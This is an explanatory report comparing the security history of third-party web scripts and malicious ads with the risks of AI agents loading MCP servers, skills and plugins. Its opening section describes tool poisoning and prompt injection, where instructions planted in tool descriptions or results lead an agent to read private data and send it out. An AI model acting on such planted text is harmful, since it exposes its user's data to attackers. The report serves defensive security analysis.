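# What the history of third-party web scripts predicts about tools loaded by AI agents

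## How web pages and AI agents load code from others

A third-party script is JavaScript that a web page loads from a server belonging to someone other than the site's owner. Sites have loaded such scripts since the 1990s to count visitors, show ads, add a social network's buttons or reuse a code library that someone else maintains. In the 2012 paper *You Are What You Include*, Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues found at least one third-party script on 88% of the 10,000 most popular websites.

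AI agents now load code from strangers in a similar way. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model requests an action, ordinary software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. A tool is a function, such as one that searches a mailbox or edits a file, and the model learns what it does from a written description. Most people who use agents install tools that others wrote, often from a registry or marketplace, a catalogue where strangers can publish.

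The web has a long record of what goes wrong when a page runs other people's code. How far that record applies to agent tools depends on how similarly agents and web pages load code.

### The script tag and the same-origin policy

A page loads a third-party script with one line of HTML, the markup language of web pages:

```html
<script src="//cdn.example/library.js"></script>
```

When a visitor's browser reaches this line, it asks the host cdn.example for the file library.js and runs whatever the host sends back. The file may differ from the one the developer tested last month or the one the previous visitor received. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, states that the page grants the file all the privileges the page itself has.

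Browsers separate websites mainly through the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host and port in a web address. With a few exceptions, content from one origin can read and alter only content from the same origin. *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in the textbook for CS 161 at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a malicious site open in one tab, which the policy stops from reading e-mail open in another.

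A script loaded from another host takes the origin of the page that loads it, so the same-origin policy does not separate the two. CS 161 gives the example of the course's own web page loading a tracking script from Google, which then runs with the course page's origin. A frame, which displays another site inside the page, keeps the origin of the site it came from. The policy therefore protects a site against hostile pages elsewhere in the browser, but not against a hostile file that the site's own developer chose to load.

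Nikiforakis and colleagues point out that such a file can deface the site by rewriting parts of the page, or steal a visitor's credentials by reading its cookies. The file can also easily send the stolen data out, since the same-origin policy mostly restricts reading across origins and permits sending. Browsers cannot easily give the file only some of the page's privileges. Barth warned designers against giving a privilege to one resource and withholding it from another in the same origin, because browsers do not isolate the two and the second can usually get the privilege anyway.

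Developers can instead download a copy of the library, inspect it and serve it from their own machines. Nikiforakis and colleagues call this the safest choice, but someone must update the copy by hand, and visitors have to download a file that their browsers may already hold from another site. If the library fetches more code while it runs, as Google Analytics did, developers still have no control over that code.

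Anyone who loads a provider's code directly trusts that provider explicitly, and implicitly trusts any other providers whose code it loads. A developer who adds an advertising script chooses one provider, but the page may then run code from companies the developer has never heard of. If those additional scripts load into the page in the ordinary way, they have the same privileges as the advertising script.

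### How an agent loads a tool

AI agents usually load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the coding tool Cursor have adopted it, according to an Anthropic announcement reported by TechInformed, a trade publication. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol, and many of these servers run on the user's own computer rather than on a remote machine. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole public MCP registry and found that 73% of its version records listed a package to download and 36% listed a remote address, with some listing both.

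Loading begins when a user types an entry into a settings file or clicks an install button in the client, the application the agent works in. Sometimes it begins without any action by the user. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, mentions software that automatically looks up tool names in public registries.

The client then starts the program, or connects to it over the network, and requests a list of its tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. The client copies the descriptions into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output.

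Suppose the user asks about the weather in New York. The model matches the request to the description of a weather tool and supplies "New York" as the input. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 specification, calls tools "model-controlled" for this reason, but advises that a human always be able to refuse a call. The client sends the call to the server, the server runs its code, and the answer goes into the model's context.

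A local server runs this code under the user's account. A remote server runs it on the operator's machine and often holds an access token, which lets it act in one of the user's accounts. This token can grant more access than the task needs. The NSA describes how users of a server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, gave its tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories.

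A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes loading in stages. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the full instructions, which may refer it to further files. The model can also run a skill's scripts without first reading them. In the article's example, a script extracts the fields of a PDF form, and neither the script nor the PDF enters the model's context. This saves effort, but it also means a model can execute a stranger's code that neither it nor the user has read.

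In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one plugin can bundle skills, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. A plugin can also depend on other plugins, which Claude Code installs and enables too, according to Anthropic's documentation, so trusting one plugin again means implicitly trusting others. The install screen normally lists what a plugin will add, but for some marketplaces it can show only a notice that the components will be known at installation.

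### A script tag beside a configuration entry

The agent counterpart of the script tag is a few lines in a settings file. This entry follows the Model Context Protocol project's guide for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application:

```json
"filesystem": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y",
           "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
           "/Users/username/Desktop"]
}
```

The first line is a label. The command npx fetches a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and runs it. According to npm's documentation, "-y" skips the confirmation prompt before installation. The package name comes next, without a version number, so the entry does not fix which release will run. The last item is a folder that the server may open. This package comes from the protocol's developers, but the entry could name anyone's package instead.

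| | Script tag | MCP configuration entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the component | The site's developer, or a script already on the page | The user, an employer, or the author of a plugin that bundles it |
| Who can change it later | Whoever controls the host, at any time | For a local server, the package's publisher, by a new release; for a remote one, its operator, at any time |
| What authority it gets | Whatever the page can do, inside the browser | For a local server, whatever the user's account can do on the machine; for a remote one, whatever the user's token permits |
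| Who is harmed | The site's visitors, then the site | The user, and anyone whose data the user can reach |

A local MCP server is more dangerous than a third-party web script in terms of what it can access. A hostile script controls the page, but the browser keeps it away from other origins and the visitor's files. The folder named in the server's configuration entry is a much weaker limit. The Model Context Protocol guide warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could. This particular server is written to stay within the folder, but a different package could access files outside it.

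Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each file operation that the model requests, but the server program has been running since the application started and can act without being called. Installation therefore matters a great deal, and early clients handled it badly. According to a proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol, "one-click" installs could run commands that users had never seen. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients with such a feature to show the exact command and get explicit approval. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact.

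Local and remote servers differ in how they can change after a user starts using them. The security blogger Schneider points out that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its tools' descriptions at will, whereas a local server changes only when the user installs an updated package. Schneider adds that few users inspect what an update changed. Automatic updates also make the difference smaller. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default automatically updates plugins from most of the company's official marketplaces, but not from third-party ones. Remote servers are still more like script tags than local servers are. The Model Context Protocol explicitly allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and the server can notify the client when it does. In the specification's message sequence, the client then fetches the new list without asking the user to approve it. The NSA found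 the same weakness in practice, with trusted servers often able to gain new capabilities or data access without fresh consent.

The last row of the table may matter most. A web developer who includes a carelessly written advertising script exposes visitors, who did not choose the script and cannot see it. An agent's user mostly bears the risk themselves. This should make users more careful than web developers were, provided they can tell a good tool from a bad one. In workplaces, however, the person who chooses a tool may again not be the one exposed to it, because an employer can install plugins that staff cannot remove.

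### Code that runs and text that the model reads

In every harm described so far, a stranger's program runs with someone else's authority and misuses it. This report calls that the code route. Both web scripts and agent tools can cause harm this way.

Tools can also affect an agent through text. A tool's description, a skill's instructions and the results of a call all enter the model's context, and the model may act on them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote on the project's blog in March that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an e-mail or a calendar event. An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, a technique known as tool poisoning. The harmful server then needs no harmful code, because its text can lead the model to read private data with one legitimate tool and send it away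 with another.

Text on a web page can deceive a human visitor, but the browser does not follow instructions written in it. Barth describes how browsers use a file's declared type to decide how much authority to give it. A script gets the full authority of its origin, and an image gets none. Web developers can rely on this, for instance by serving a stranger's upload strictly as an image. A model's context has no dependable equivalent. A weather report and an instruction to forward the user's mail both arrive as text, and whether that text carries authority depends on how the model responds to it.

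A developer can, at least in principle, read a script and decide whether it is safe. But the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol argue that with the text route, risk depends on the whole session, because one cannot judge whether a tool that searches e-mail is safe without knowing which other tools the agent has. They also report that most clients treat anything installed as trusted and draw no further distinctions. Tools can carry labels such as "read-only", but the server supplies them, so a dishonest operator can falsify them.

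### What should recur

The NSA likens MCP to "early web protocols", which were released with a loose design that left safety to whoever implemented them. That comparison is a reasonable starting point. Kraishan instead compares MCP servers with npm and other package registries, which are arguably a closer precedent for local servers because a local server is an installed program.

The patterns from the web's history most likely to recur with agent tools are those that depended only on features the two systems share. In both, someone else can change a component after its adoption, components have full authority by default, and trust passes implicitly along chains that nobody chose as a whole. Attackers will therefore probably target popular providers instead of their many users. Predictions about defences are less certain. The web's defences could rely on the browser, a single program between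 every script and every visitor, and on a firm line between code and other content. Agent clients vary in what they enforce, and language models have no such line.

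## Who loads whose scripts on the web, 2000 to 2025

How much an attacker gains by taking over a script provider depends on how many sites load its code, directly or through another provider. Since 2012, several research groups have measured this by building an inclusion graph, which links each website or provider to the providers it loads code from. They counted slightly different things, so their figures can't be read as one series.

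### How to build an inclusion graph

A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, has to run a page's code to find scripts that other scripts add. If it only downloaded the page and listed the addresses in its script tags, it would miss them. Google Analytics, for example, came as a few lines of code that developers pasted into their pages. When a browser ran those lines, they checked whether the page used an encrypted connection, assembled the matching address at Google and wrote a new script tag into the page.

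In their first trials, Nikiforakis and colleagues found that reading a page's code without running it missed some scripts. They switched to HtmlUnit, a browser without a window, which executes scripts as an ordinary browser would. It identified itself as Firefox 3.6, so their crawl missed any scripts that sites sent only to other browsers. *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that running the code of browser add-ons revealed many more remotely hosted scripts than reading it did.

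The 2012 graph linked each site to all the hosts it loaded from, but did not show which script had brought in which host. *Security Challenges in an Increasingly Tangled Web* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2017) included that information. The researchers modified Chromium, the open-source basis for Google Chrome, to record every network request, and used the records to rebuild each page as a tree. *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) used similar trees, linking one element to another only if the first caused the second to load. In such trees, explicitly trusted providers are at level 1 and implicitly trusted ones are at level 2 or deeper.

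A crawl never captures the whole graph. Most of the later studies visited only home pages, but this misses fairly little. Kumar and colleagues compared home pages with five inner pages of the same sites and found that the home page alone used 87% of all the external domains. The timing of visits matters more. When they loaded 1,000 sites every hour for five days, the first visit revealed only 57% of the external domains. *The Chain of Implicit Trust* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2019) reports steadier results from daily crawls of 1,500 sites, where about 95% of domains persisted from one day to the next. Most of the domains that changed were ones the sites trusted implicitly. Counts from a single visit are therefore best read as minimums, especially for the deeper levels.

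### The 10,000 most popular sites in 2012

Nikiforakis and colleagues visited up to 500 pages on each of the top 10,000 sites ranked by Alexa, a web traffic company. The 3.3 million pages contained 8.4 million remote script inclusions, which pointed to 301,968 different files on 20,225 hosts. In this crawl, 88% of the sites had third-party scripts.

Most sites loaded scripts from only a few hosts, but some used far more, up to 295. That count covers hundreds of pages, so a single visitor is unlikely to encounter every host. Lauinger and colleagues looked only at home pages and found a median of 5 external script hosts on popular sites, with a maximum of 50.

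A few files ran on a large share of the sites. Google's main analytics script ran on 68% of them, and Google supplied five of the ten most common files.

To see how this came about, Nikiforakis and colleagues used the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. They chose one page per site, took one copy for each year from 2000 to 2010, and compared each with the one before.

| Year | Sites with usable copies | Share that had added a remote script | Average number of new provider domains per page |
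|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,744 | 24% | 1.41 |
| 2004 | 2,900 | 30% | 1.67 |
| 2007 | 4,926 | 36% | 1.67 |
| 2010 | 8,080 | 45% | 2.10 |

The early rows cover few sites, and all the sites had become popular by 2012. The researchers also favoured pages with many remote scripts, so the numbers for an ordinary page would probably be lower. The series counts additions but not removals. The upward trend still looks real, because the share stayed around 30% from 2002 to 2006 and rose mostly afterwards, when the sample was already large.

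### Abandoned and misspelled hosts

A script tag stays in a page after its provider is gone. If the provider's domain name lapses, anyone can register it and answer requests for the script. Visitors to the site still fetch the file, so the new owner does not need to break into anything or lure anyone to a particular page.

Nikiforakis and colleagues searched the script providers in their crawl for domains that anyone could register. They excluded providers whose domains ranked among the million most popular, which left 4,225. They then looked for names that no longer led to a server, checked the public ownership records, and tried to register the names that had no record. They found 56 available domains, and 47 of the top 10,000 sites were still loading scripts from them.

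They bought two of these domains and logged the requests for 15 days, answering each with an error page that explained the experiment. One was blogtools.us, which had belonged to a service for making news feeds. It received 80,466 visits from pages on 24 domains, including goldprice.org, a popular gold-price site. The other, hbotapadmin.com, had belonged to the television network HBO, whose pages still requested a script from it. It received 4,615 visits.

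Six of the 56 domains had never belonged to a provider, because the developers had mistyped the address. Unlike a visitor's typo, a developer's typo puts everyone who opens the page at risk. The researchers registered googlesyndicatio.com, which is missing the final "n" of one of Google's advertising domains, and in 15 days it drew 163,188 unique visitors from 1,185 domains. Nearly half of those domains were Brazilian blogs with the same snippet of code, which the bloggers had apparently copied from one another. One page with the error dated from October 2009, so the mistake had gone uncorrected for more than two years.

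Criminals had also exploited misspelled addresses in script tags. One such address, a misspelling of worldofwarcraft.com in another site's script tag, had spread malware in January 2012, according to Google's Safe Browsing service.

Only about one top site in 200 loaded a script from a provider whose domain anyone could buy. The fault was easy to fix, since the script had stopped working and a routine check for errors would have revealed it. It
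 persisted on well-known sites anyway, which suggests that many developers never looked at their script tags again after adding them. The crawl also found other signs of neglect, such as 133 inclusions that made the browser request a script from the visitor's own computer. Developers had probably written these while testing on their own machines and forgotten to change them.

### Careful and careless sites

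A site can limit its risk by choosing providers that maintain their servers well. To find out whether sites did so, Nikiforakis and colleagues gave sites and providers a maintenance score, using only signs an outsider could check. These included whether the domain registration was current, how well the owner had set up encryption and protected cookies, and whether the server software was out of date.

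They had no data to show how much each sign should count, so they set the weights by hand and then tested the score on sites with a known history. Of 888 sites that attackers had defaced, 57% scored 60 or less, compared with 41% of 1,702 sites into which attackers had injected scripts, 17% of 4,500 sites picked at random, and 5 of 141 American banks. This is decent evidence that the score measures something relevant, though it does not measure how likely a given provider is to suffer a break-in.

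Well-maintained sites chose better providers. More than 60% of poorly maintained sites loaded scripts from the worst-scoring providers, compared with less than 12% of well-maintained ones. But about a quarter of the scripts on well-maintained sites still came from low-scoring providers. Criteo, an advertising company whose server accepted weak encryption, supplied scripts to 117 of the top 10,000 sites, including eBay's German site.

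### Providers that bring in other providers

Ikram and colleagues used Kumar and colleagues' crawler to load the home pages of about 200,000 popular sites. On 49.7% of the sites, at least one provider brought in content from somewhere else. For scripts alone, the figure was 49.5%.

Kumar and colleagues had found much lower numbers two years earlier. In their crawl of the top million sites, 33% loaded some content implicitly. For scripts, the figure was 9%, or 13% among the top 100,000 sites. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues did not count a provider's script that fetched more files from the provider's own servers, whereas Ikram and colleagues seem to have counted everything at level 2 or deeper that came from outside the site. The narrower count is more useful for security, because a second file from Google does not add another company to trust.

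The companies that do appear this way are mostly in advertising. Kumar and colleagues found 64 implicitly trusted files from 44 domains on the *Los Angeles Times* home page. They also found that code from Casale Media, an advertising company, loaded content from 65 other domains. Even the three most common domains appeared in only 5 to 7% of page loads, so a developer who opened the page once would have missed most of them.

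A long chain does not necessarily involve many companies. The longest that Ikram and colleagues found, on the Russian news site rg.ru, had 38 levels but consisted of two companies' domains repeatedly calling each other. About 85% of the sites they visited had chains of fewer than three levels.

Ikram and colleagues then checked all 68,828 third-party domains with VirusTotal, a service that combines results from dozens of security tools. They called a domain suspicious if at least ten tools flagged it. Only 1.2% of the domains were suspicious by this measure, yet 73% of the sites loaded something from at least one of them.

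Most of that reach came from a single domain, google-analytics.com, which 51 tools flagged. According to Ikram and colleagues, it had been loading content from sf-helper.net, a domain known for spreading adware and spyware. They could not explain why, and the loading had stopped by October 2018. Counting Google Analytics as harmless reduces the number of exposed sites by 63%, to roughly 27% of the sample. The label "suspicious" is also broad, covering everything from sending private data without encryption to distributing malware. When the researchers ran the suspicious scripts in a test environment, nearly 99% of the downloaded files they could examine were adware or programs that fraudulently click on ads, and 0.5% were trojans. The 73% figure is therefore better evidence of how many sites a few providers reach than of how common serious malware was.

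Implicit trust also accounted for the smaller part of the exposure. About 61% of sites loaded something suspicious from a provider they had chosen themselves, while 5% of all sites and 13% of news sites did so from a provider at level 2. Deeper providers are harder to remove, however. A site owner can delete a bad script tag, but removing a level 2 provider means dropping the company that brought it in, and the site's income may depend on that company.

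### A few companies on most pages

Kumar and colleagues crawled the top million sites in October 2016. The median home page loaded 73 files, 23 of them from other domains. They compared their results with those of an earlier study and found that the external share of all files had risen from 30% in 2011 to 64%.

A few companies supplied many of these files. Google served content to 82% of the sites, Facebook to 34% and Twitter to 11%. Kumar and colleagues also grouped the files by the network that delivered them, which can show that providers with different names and owners keep their files in the same place. The five largest content delivery networks (CDNs), which host files for many sites, delivered content to 60% of the top million sites. Nearly half of the sites loaded scripts from a CDN. The cloud companies Amazon and SoftLayer served 37% of the sites, largely because popular advertising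 services rented servers from them.

Dependence on other companies' scripts also kept some sites from switching to encryption. Browsers block unencrypted scripts on encrypted pages, so a site cannot switch until all its script providers offer encryption. This prevented 28% of the sites that still lacked encryption from switching. One tracking script from comScore, an audience-measurement company, was an obstacle for 27% of the top 10,000 sites.

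### Old libraries that nobody updates

A provider that no attacker has taken over can still put a site at risk by serving old code. Lauinger and colleagues visited 133,000 sites in May 2016, half of them popular and half drawn at random from all .com addresses. They looked for 72 common JavaScript libraries and had reliable records of security flaws for 11 of them. About 37% of the sites used at least one library version with a known flaw. The median popular site used a library version 1,177 days older than the newest release.

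A site that loads a flawed library is not always exploitable, since it may never use the faulty function. But the researchers had flaw records for only 11 libraries, so they must have missed some flawed ones.

Their results give mixed support to the advice to download a library and serve one's own copy. Among popular sites, 38% of self-hosted copies of jQuery, the most common library, had a known flaw, against 35% of copies loaded from elsewhere. In the random sample, 42% of self-hosted copies had one, against 63% of the others. Some CDNs offered to send the newest compatible version automatically, but only about 1% of the sites with jQuery used this, and Google stopped offering it. Even with such updates, fewer than 3% of popular sites could have removed all their known flaws without moving to a version that might break something.

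Code from advertisers, trackers and social widgets was often worse than the site's own. In the random sample, 89% of the jQuery copies that came with such code had a known flaw, compared with 46% of other copies. On popular sites the difference was only about one percentage point, possibly because those sites deal with more reputable advertisers.

Nobody seems to have been in charge of the page as a whole. Among popular sites that used jQuery, 11% loaded two or more versions of it into the same document. The home page of Mississippi's state website, ms.gov, loaded one copy itself, and its other scripts loaded twelve more.

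Financial sites did worst of all the categories, with 52% using a flawed library, although banks had done very well on the maintenance score four years earlier. The two studies looked at different samples, but their results are compatible. The maintenance score did not examine the code that runs in visitors' browsers, and an organisation can neglect that code while keeping its servers in good order.

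### The web in 2025

HTTP Archive's *2025 Web Almanac*, a yearly report by volunteer experts, covers 17.2 million websites. Its figures come mainly from a crawl in July 2025. According to its chapter *Third Parties*, at least 90% of pages still load something from another company. The median desktop page makes 83 requests to third parties, and the median rises to 129 among the 1,000 most popular sites. These counts include images and other files as well as scripts.

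Requests rose from the year before, by 5 for the median desktop page and by 15 among the top 1,000, while the number of different third-party domains per page fell. Google owns nine of the ten most common domains, and Facebook owns the other. HTTP Archive found a median chain depth of 3 in both 2024 and 2025. The longest chain in 2025 had 2,285 links, presumably another case of scripts calling each other in a loop.

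The number of domains may have fallen less than the measurements show. Some sites now give a provider's server a name under their own domain, so its files appear to come from the site. Others pass data to trackers from their own servers, where a crawler cannot observe it. HTTP Archive also notes that its crawler does not scroll, so it misses anything that loads further down the page. Its numbers are again minimums, and the first two practices make the real graph harder to observe each year.

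The evidence of a retreat from shared hosts is firmer for fonts. The share of desktop sites using Google Fonts fell from 57% to 54% in a year, and about a third of all sites now serve all their custom fonts themselves. One reason is that browsers have begun to keep a separate cache for each site. A visitor who downloaded a font on one site must now download it again on the next, so a shared host saves less time than it used to. The same change weakens the speed argument for loading script libraries from shared hosts.

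### Why the number of providers matters

A simple calculation shows how these counts translate into risk. Suppose a site loads scripts from k providers, and that attackers compromise each one in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. A single provider gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all k of them do so with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one fails is

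1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a site with 5 providers has a yearly risk of about 0.5%. Five is the median that Lauinger and colleagues found on popular sites. With 295 providers, the maximum that Nikiforakis and colleagues found, the risk is about 26%. The same calculation works for a user who has installed k MCP servers. The user is worse off in one respect, because a website may spread its providers over hundreds of pages, while all of a user's local servers run under the same account.

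Real providers differ in how safe they are, and one careless provider can add more risk than all the others combined. If four of the five have a risk of 0.1% and the fifth has a risk of 5%, the total is about 5.4%. Removing the fifth would reduce the total far more than removing the other four.

The assumption of independence is even less realistic. Providers rent from the same cloud companies, store files on the same CDNs, and have suppliers of their own. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018), a study of the top 100,000 sites, describes how Netflix relied on a Symantec service that itself relied on Verisign to look up internet addresses. If a site's 295 hosts all used one CDN and could fail only when it failed, the site's yearly risk would be the CDN's, not 26%. The formula can therefore overstate the risk to a single site.

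When many sites share providers, compromises happen in fewer years but affect many sites at once. Imagine 1,000 sites with five providers each, and again a yearly risk of 0.1% per provider. If no two sites share a provider, attackers will compromise about five sites in a typical year and almost never more than 15. If all 1,000 sites use the same five providers, the average is still about five sites a year, but in 99.5% of years no site is compromised, and in the remaining 0.5% all 1,000 are. The web is much closer to the second case. Google Analytics is the clearest example, since a fault in what it loaded was enough to raise Ikram and colleagues' estimate of exposed sites from about a quarter to nearly three quarters.

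The value of p also differs between popular and obscure providers. Big companies generally defend their servers better, but a successful break-in at one gives an attacker far more victims. Inclusion graphs can't show which effect is stronger, because they record which providers could do harm but not how often harm occurs.

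## Malicious advertising and resold ad space

Advertising companies brought in much of the implicitly trusted code that Kumar and colleagues found on popular sites. Malvertising, the use of online advertising to deliver malware or scams, exploits this trust. An attacker who buys an ad can reach the visitors of a well-defended site without breaking into it.

### How an ad reaches a page

A site that sells ad space, called a publisher, pastes an ad tag into its page. The tag is a short piece of HTML or JavaScript that requests an ad from an ad network whenever someone opens the page. The network may return an ad or, as Li, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Knowing Your Enemy* (2012), resell the space. If it resells the space, the browser receives code that fetches a tag from a second network, which can resell the space again.

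To increase their revenue, some ad networks buy ad space as if they were advertisers, then auction it as if they were the publisher. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) calls this practice ad arbitration. The publisher knows which network it signed up with, but not which company will fill the space for a given visitor.

Publishers can't easily find malicious ads by checking their own sites, either, because networks choose ads partly by the visitor's location and past behaviour. Edge (2009), in *All the malware that's fit to print*, points out that a site's owner may never see an ad aimed at another region, and may learn of it only when users complain.

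The ad itself usually sits in a frame and, unlike the network's tag, cannot read the page. But Zarras and colleagues describe how a script in the frame can still send the whole browser tab to another address, such as a phishing site. An ad can also exploit a flaw in the browser or one of its plugins, or persuade the visitor to install something.

### The New York Times in 2009

In September 2009, some readers of *The New York Times* website saw a pop-up, styled like a Windows message, warning that their computers were infected and offering antivirus software for sale. According to Edge, anyone who downloaded the suggested fix got malware instead.

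The attackers had bought the ad space from the newspaper itself. SC Magazine's *New York Times inadvertently sold ad space to hackers* gives the newspaper's account. The buyer posed as Vonage, an internet phone company that had advertised with the paper before, and the site's advertising staff approved the ad. Because of that history, the staff also let the buyer deliver it through an outside ad company that the *Times* had never approved.

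The buyer ran legitimate-looking ads for a week, a *Times* spokeswoman said in TechSpot's *New York Times website victim of ad scam*. The buyer switched to the virus warning over the weekend. The newspaper's page didn't have to change, because its code already loaded whatever the outside server sent.

An outside company handled about half of the site's ads, and the *Times* did not check those, but its own staff had approved this ad. Checking the code more closely might not have helped much. Edge notes that nothing in the top-level code was particularly suspicious unless one knew that the domain it called, tradenton.com, did not belong to a real ad company. Honest advertisers also used outside servers, so an unfamiliar address was weak evidence of fraud. Confirming with Vonage that the buyer represented it would have been a better check.

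Ad salespeople had reasons not to question buyers closely. Virus Bulletin's *Murky waters internet anatomy malvertising and other e threats* (2013) quotes a warning from the OTA, an online trust group, about buyers who invented a company, paid in advance and claimed to have an urgent campaign. Some attackers bypassed salespeople by stealing ad server login details and altering ads that were already running.

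### How attackers hid ads from reviewers

A reviewer who rechecks an ad after approval can catch a substitution, but only if the attacker shows the reviewer the harmful version. Li and colleagues documented a 2011 campaign that avoided showing reviewers that version. Between June and August, it reached pages from 65 publishers, including the home page of freeonlinegames.com, then about the 2,400th most popular site in the world.

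The attackers set up their own ad network, adsloader.com, whose name resembled that of a legitimate company, adloader.com. The network obtained ad space through DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange. When a visitor opened the games site, the request passed through two Google-owned ad domains to adsloader.com, which displayed an ordinary picture and inserted an invisible frame. The frame led through another domain to a fake virus scanner.

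Each server in the chain decided separately whom to attack:

- The ad network sent a given internet address to the scam only once, and only if the visitor used Internet Explorer. It did nothing harmful if the browser failed to report which page the visitor had come from.
- The intermediate domain sent nothing malicious to certain ranges of addresses, including Amazon's cloud, where security companies could rent machines for scanning.
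- The fake scanner attacked only users of Internet Explorer 6.

A reviewer who used Firefox or pasted the ad's address directly into a browser would have seen only the picture. Someone who saw the attack and reloaded the page to show a colleague would probably not have seen it again.

The attackers also rotated their domains. During the campaign, they used more than 24 ad networks, 16 intermediate domains and 84 fake scanners. Google's Safe Browsing caught 4 of the intermediate domains and 11 of the scanners, but none of the ad networks. The attackers could therefore replace whatever Google blocked and keep buying ad space.

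### Yahoo at the turn of 2014

Unlike a fake virus scanner, the malicious ads that appeared on Yahoo around New Year 2014 did not need the visitor's cooperation. Fox-IT, a security company that monitors its clients' networks, noticed infections among people who had visited yahoo.com. Fox-IT's *Detection of the infection* (2014) traces the infections to ads that Yahoo's own ad server delivered.

The ads were frames loaded from outside domains. They redirected the browser to an exploit kit, a ready-made package that tries to break into each visitor's computer through known flaws. This kit used flaws in Java, then a common browser plugin, to install several kinds of malware, including the banking trojan ZeuS.

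The earliest signs of infection dated from December 30, but the attackers registered two of the ad domains on January 1, so they were apparently adding domains during the attack. Traffic to the exploit kit fell sharply on the evening of January 3, when Yahoo seemed to be taking action. Cisco's *Malicious ads from Yahoo just the tip of the iceberg* identified older domains that the same group had apparently used for the same purpose since November 28.

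Fox-IT estimated from a sample of traffic that the malicious site received 300,000 visits an hour. It multiplied this by 9%, a typical success rate for such attacks, to estimate 27,000 infections an hour. Nobody measured the success rate in this case, so the infection estimate is much less certain than the visit estimate. Zarras and colleagues repeat the infection estimate, but they rely on Fox-IT for it.

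### How common malicious ads were

Li and colleagues visited the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days from June to September 2011, and loaded each page three times per visit to see different ads. Their crawler identified itself as Internet Explorer 6 and deleted its cookies after each page, which made it look like a suitable victim. It never clicked on anything. About 53,100 of the pages led to ads or ad trackers.

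The researchers first checked every address in the ad chains with Safe Browsing and Microsoft's Forefront scanner, which together flagged 286 pages. They then used these cases to train a detector, MadTracer, which examined the domains that ads passed through and ignored the ads' content. Three addresses in a row with no known connection to publishing or advertising appeared in 15.5% of the known malicious chains, compared with only 0.23% of the others. MadTracer combined this sign with others, such as how common a domain was and how long its owner had registered it for.

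After another month of crawling, MadTracer had flagged 617 pages, over 1% of the pages with ads. About 5% of the chains it flagged were false alarms. Around two fifths of the pages involved click fraud, in which a site secretly sends its visitors' browsers to ads to collect payment for clicks. That cheats advertisers but does not necessarily harm visitors.

Click fraud also explains most of the paper's headline result, that MadTracer caught 15 times as many malicious chains as the two scanners combined. In October, MadTracer flagged 4,072 chains and the scanners flagged 258, but 3,422 of MadTracer's were click fraud, which mostly involves no malware for a scanner to find. For scams and malware alone, MadTracer caught about three times as many chains as the scanners.

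Resale played a large part. Of the malicious chains the two scanners identified, 64% involved more than one ad network. DoubleClick appeared in 101 of the malicious chains, and 93 of those also involved at least one other network. Safe Browsing took on average 10.5 days longer than MadTracer to report a chain, but a malicious domain typically stayed active for about three days, so the attackers had often moved on by the time a warning appeared.

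Over three months, Zarras and colleagues collected 673,596 different ads from popular, obscure and randomly chosen sites, and from pages that an antivirus company had previously seen misbehaving. They ran the ads in an emulated browser, checked the domains against 49 blacklists, and sent any downloaded software to VirusTotal. About 1% of the ads (6,601) looked malicious.

Blacklists flagged nearly three quarters of those 6,601 cases. Such lists often contain errors, although the researchers counted a domain only if more than five lists included it. They caught malicious programs in 68 cases and malicious Flash files in 31. The 1% is also a share of distinct ads rather than of ad views. The figure is decent evidence that bad ads were common, but a poor guide to any one visitor's risk of infection.

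Popular sites offered no protection:

| Group of sites | Share of all ads | Share of malicious ads |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular | 76.6% | 82.3% |
| 10,000 least popular of the top million | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| More than 23,000 others | 11.8% | 11.5% |

An ad on one of the most popular sites was about twice as likely to be malicious as an ad on one of the least popular. Zarras and colleagues think attackers did not care which sites carried their ads, as long as they infected many people.

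The choice of ad network mattered more. At some networks, more than a third of the ads were malicious. Most of these networks were small, but one network with a significant amount of malvertising served almost 3% of all the ads in the study.

A site that chose a reputable network could still show malicious ads, because networks resold ad space to one another. They sold the space up to 15 times for harmless ads and up to 30 times for malicious ones. Only 2% of malicious ads came through chains of more than 15 sales, and some came directly from the first network. In the longest chains, well-known networks took part in the early auctions, but the last auctions typically involved only networks that the researchers had already linked to malicious ads.

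Publishers themselves could have prevented one of these attacks, in which an ad redirects the whole tab, by adding a "sandbox" attribute to the ad's frame. HTML5, then the newest version of the web's markup language, supported the attribute, but none of the sites in the crawl used it.

### What networks, publishers and browsers did

After the attack, the *Times* said it would no longer let advertisers use unfamiliar outside companies to deliver ads. That rule would have blocked the fake Vonage ad, but it does little to stop malicious ads in space that a network resells.

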